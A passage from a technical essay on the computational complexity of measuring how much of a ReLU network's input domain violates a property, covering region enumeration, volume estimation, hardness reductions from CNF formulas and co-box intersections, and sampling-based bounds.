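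*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead goes through the network layer by layer. Within each region of the earlier layers, its algorithm finds the neurons of the next layer whose hyperplanes cross the region, and lists the parts into which these hyperplanes cut it. Every part contains at least one final region, so every branch of the search leads to one. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) explores the possible patterns for networks in which some connections bypass a layer.

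All these methods require solving many linear programs. With one per neuron and region, the networks in the last row of the table require about 320 million, which would take nearly four days on one processor at a thousandth of a second each. The collision-avoidance networks that are a standard test for verifiers have five inputs and 300 neurons. By the one-layer formula, such a network has about 2 × 10^10 regions, and listing them at the same speed would take about 190 years.

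With two inputs, listing regions can be a better choice than splitting boxes. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* reports exact violation rates, over a grid of possible inputs, for three networks with two inputs and 64 neurons. Its method halves boxes until a verifier shows that each is entirely safe or entirely violating, which took 196 to 234 minutes per network. The one-layer formula gives about 2,100 regions for a network of this size. Listing them would require solving about 130,000 linear programs, which would take about two minutes. With five or ten inputs, the box method reached its 24-hour time limit.

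A program that looks only for regions with violations can skip any branch that bounds on the output prove safe. This is how verifiers handle networks with far too many regions to list. How many branches the program can skip depends on how tight the bounds are, and it may have to examine exponentially many before finding any violation.

Stargalla and colleagues show that even counting the regions is #P-hard for a network with one hidden layer. A formula gives the count for almost all weights, but the hard cases have specially related weights. For example, take a graph and give the network one neuron ReLU(x_i − x_j) for each edge. Whether a neuron is active depends on which end of its edge has the larger coordinate, so each full-dimensional region corresponds to a way of directing the edges without creating a cycle. A triangle's edges can be directed in eight ways, two of which are cycles,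 so its three neurons make six regions. Counting these acyclic orientations is #P-hard for general graphs.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that even approximating the number of linear pieces of the network's function is NP-hard when the network has two or more hidden layers. They prove this for several definitions of a piece, but not for activation regions. The folding example shows that computing the volume doesn't require either kind of count.

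### Measuring and adding the polytopes

After finding the regions, a program has to measure a polytope in each one. This is easier because the regions tend to have few facets. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, the regions of a fully connected network have at most 2d facets on average, whatever its width and depth. In one dimension, for example, N boundary points make N + 1 intervals and each point is an end of two of them, so the intervals have an average of 2N/(N + 1) ends, which is less than 2. In five dimensions, the networks with 64 neurons had an average of 9.8 facets per region, so most of the 64 inequalities are redundant and a typical region has about as many facets as a box. Regions that contain training data tend to have more facets.

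If d and the number of layers are fixed, the upper bound on the number of regions is polynomial in N. Computing each volume also takes polynomial time, so computing the exact sum does too. However, the exponent grows with both d and the number of layers, and in higher dimensions the volumes have to be estimated with random walks. In 30 dimensions with a 10% error, the best known query bound is about 2.8 million membership tests per polytope, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

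The total error is easy to control. Let v_i be the true volumes and ṽ_i the estimates. If every estimate has relative error at most ε, then

|Σ ṽ_i − Σ v_i| ≤ Σ |ṽ_i − v_i| ≤ ε·Σ v_i,

so the sum also has relative error at most ε, even with a billion terms. Inclusion–exclusion lacks this property because it subtracts terms. For disjoint polytopes, random errors even tend to cancel. If 10,000 polytopes have equal volumes and their estimates are independent and correct on average, a standard error of 50% in each leaves only 0.5% in the sum.

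The chances of failure add up, but a failure probability of 0.05/r for each of the r estimates is enough to be 95% sure that all are within their limits. Repeating each estimate and taking the median achieves this, and the number of runs per estimate grows only logarithmically with r.

Missing regions are a more serious source of error. If a search stops early, after measuring the regions it has found and the violations inside them, the total violating volume is at least the amount found and at most that amount plus the volume of the unexplored part of the domain. Eight million regions out of a trillion might cover nearly all of the domain or almost none of it, so we can't infer coverage from the number of regions found.

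Estimating the sum from a random sample of regions fails if a few regions hold much of the volume. Suppose one region out of a million has volume 1/2 and the others have equal volumes that add up to 1/2. A random sample of 1,000 regions misses the large one with probability 99.9%, and scaling up the sample's volume then gives about 1/2 instead of 1.

To avoid this, one has to choose large regions more often. Sampling inputs uniformly does this, because an input lands in each region with probability proportional to the region's volume. Running the network once on the input gives the region's activation pattern, and a program can then compute the exact fraction of the region that violates the property instead of checking only the sampled input. The average of these fractions has the same mean as the average of yes-or-no checks and a smaller variance. But uniform sampling favors large regions,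 which aren't necessarily those with violations. Wei and colleagues cite a result that the chance of finding small regions by uniform sampling falls exponentially as the dimension grows.

Karp and Luby's method doesn't help either, because it needs the very list of volumes that is missing.

### A formula hidden in a network

Methods that avoid listing regions face the same difficulty. A small network can encode a CNF formula so that the network's violating set has positive volume exactly when the formula has a solution. Stargalla and colleagues use such a network to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one linear piece. Computing the volume is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

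Suppose the formula has d variables, and let the domain be the cube [0, 1]^d, whose corners represent the assignments. Give the literal x_j the value x_j and the literal ¬x_j the value 1 − x_j. With a = 1/(d + 1), the network computes

g(x) = a − Σ_j min(x_j, 1 − x_j) − Σ_clauses max(0, 1 − sum of the clause's literals).

On the cube, min(x_j, 1 − x_j) equals x_j − max(0, 2x_j − 1), so two neurons per variable and one per clause are enough. The property is that the output never exceeds zero.

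At a corner that satisfies the formula, both sums are zero and g equals a. Since g is continuous, it is also positive on a small region of positive volume around the corner.

Suppose g(x) is positive at some point x. Then the first sum is less than a, so every coordinate of x is within a of 0 or 1, and x is close to one corner. If this corner violated a clause, every literal in the clause would have a value below a at x. A clause has at most d literals, so its term in the second sum would exceed 1 − d·a = a, and g(x) would be negative. The corner therefore satisfies the formula. If the formula has no solution, g is never positive and the violating volume is zero.

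For example, (¬x_1) ∧ (x_1 ∨ x_2) has only one solution, with x_1 false and x_2 true. The network's violating set is a region of area 1/54 at the corner (0, 1). Adding the clause x_1 ∨ ¬x_2 removes the solution, and the area drops to zero.

As with approximate counting for CNF formulas, an algorithm that approximates the volume within any factor, however large, would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm would prove P = NP, and a randomized one would give every problem in NP an efficient randomized algorithm. So the violating volume has no FPRAS unless NP problems are much easier than most researchers believe.

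Exact computation is at least as hard. Even a network with no ReLU neurons can output a linear function a·x, and the inputs with a·x ≤ b form a cut cube whose exact volume is #P-hard to compute. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves a discrete version of this result, that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete when inputs take only finitely many values. Its reduction turns each solution of a formula into exactly one violating input.

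For an explicit list of overlapping polytopes, by contrast, there is an FPRAS. Measuring each piece shows whether the union has positive volume and gives U to within a factor n, so sampling only has to correct for overlap. For a network, we have neither this test nor this estimate to start from, even though V = U. Explicit lists and networks differ in the same way as DNF and CNF formulas.

### Intersections of co-boxes

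A theorem of Bringmann and Friedrich shows that finding a violation does not make approximation possible, so telling zero from a tiny positive number is not the only obstacle. They define a co-box as the unit cube with a box [0, p_1] × … × [0, p_d] removed from one corner. A point of the cube lies in the co-box if x_i > p_i for at least one i, so each co-box is a union of up to d overlapping boxes. An intersection of co-boxes is therefore an AND of ORs, like a CNF formula.

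The proof reuses the earlier reduction from monotone CNF formulas, scaled to the unit cube. Each clause becomes a co-box with p_i = 1/2 if the clause contains x_i and p_i = 1 otherwise. This co-box contains exactly the cells whose assignments satisfy the clause, so the volume of the intersection of all the co-boxes is the number of solutions divided by 2^d. The earlier example (x_1 ∨ x_2) ∧ (x_2 ∨ x_3) has five solutions, so its volume is 5/8.

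A monotone formula always has a solution, so the intersection never has volume zero. But Dan Roth proved that approximating the number of solutions within a factor of 2^{d^{1−c}} is NP-hard for every constant c > 0, and the same holds for the volume.

We can see why even such a crude approximation is hard by encoding a graph as a formula, with one variable per vertex and one clause x_i ∨ x_j per edge. The false variables in a solution then form an independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. Suppose we replace each vertex by t copies and, for each edge, join every copy of one endpoint to every copy of the other. Each independent set of k vertices in the old graph then gives (2^t − 1)^k independent sets in the new one, since we can choose any non-empty set of copies for each vertex. If t is large, nearly all solutions come from the largest independent sets of the old graph,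 so even a rough count is enough to determine their size, which is NP-hard to compute.

The formula with five solutions corresponds to a path of three vertices. With ten copies of each vertex, the number of solutions becomes

1 + 3·1,023 + 1,023² = 1,049,599,

which is very close to 2^20. Dividing the exponent 20 by the ten copies gives 2, the size of the largest independent set, which consists of the two ends of the path.

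The theorem also applies to ReLU networks, because they can compute maxima and minima. A network can take the largest variable in each clause and output the smallest of these values. If an output above 1/2 counts as a violation, the violating set is exactly the intersection of the co-boxes. The input (1, …, 1) always violates the property, and the violating volume is at least 2^−d. Knowing this input and this bound in advance doesn't make the volume easier to approximate.

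For co-boxes, the union is the easy case, because what it leaves uncovered is an intersection of boxes and therefore a box.

### What uniform sampling can still provide

Estimating the violation rate with a small absolute error remains easy. Draw s uniformly random inputs, run the network on each, and take the share that violates the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error is at most e with probability at least 1 − δ if

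s ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2e²).

About 18,400 inputs are enough for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on d, N or the number of regions, and the method works for any property that one can check on a single input.

More elaborate methods should at least improve on random sampling. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* introduces CountingProVe, a randomized algorithm that repeatedly cuts the domain so that sampled violations fall evenly on both sides, and keeps one side at random. It then counts the violations exactly in the small box that remains and scales up the result. On 34 of the collision-avoidance networks, it took about four hours per network and gave intervals with an average width of 2.83 percentage points at 99% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,000 random inputs give an interval just as narrow at the same confidence, and a computer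 can run a network of this size on that many inputs in less than a second.

An absolute error of this size is not very informative when violations are rare. On five networks for which the property is known to hold, CountingProVe could only bound the violation rate below about 2% to 3%. Plain sampling gives a tighter bound. If a million random inputs contain no violation, the rate is below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. But sampling can't show that the rate is zero. In the network that encodes a formula with 50 variables, the violating volume would be below 10^−134 even if every assignment were a solution, so random inputs would almost certainly miss it.

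Estimating a violation rate p by sampling, with a relative standard error of 10%, takes about 100/p random inputs, or 100 million if p is one in a million. Sampling therefore achieves a small relative error in polynomial time only if p is known to be at least one over some polynomial in the size of the network.

It helps to sample from a smaller set that still contains all the violations. For intersections, Bringmann and Friedrich sample from the smallest of the given bodies, which makes the error proportional to that body's volume. For a network, a verifier can first prove part of the domain safe. Suppose this leaves a thousandth of the domain undecided, as a list of disjoint boxes. Choosing a box with probability proportional to its volume and then drawing a uniformly random point in it gives a uniform sample from the undecided part. If one input in a million is a violation in the whole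 domain, one in a thousand is in the undecided part, so 100,000 samples are enough instead of 100 million.
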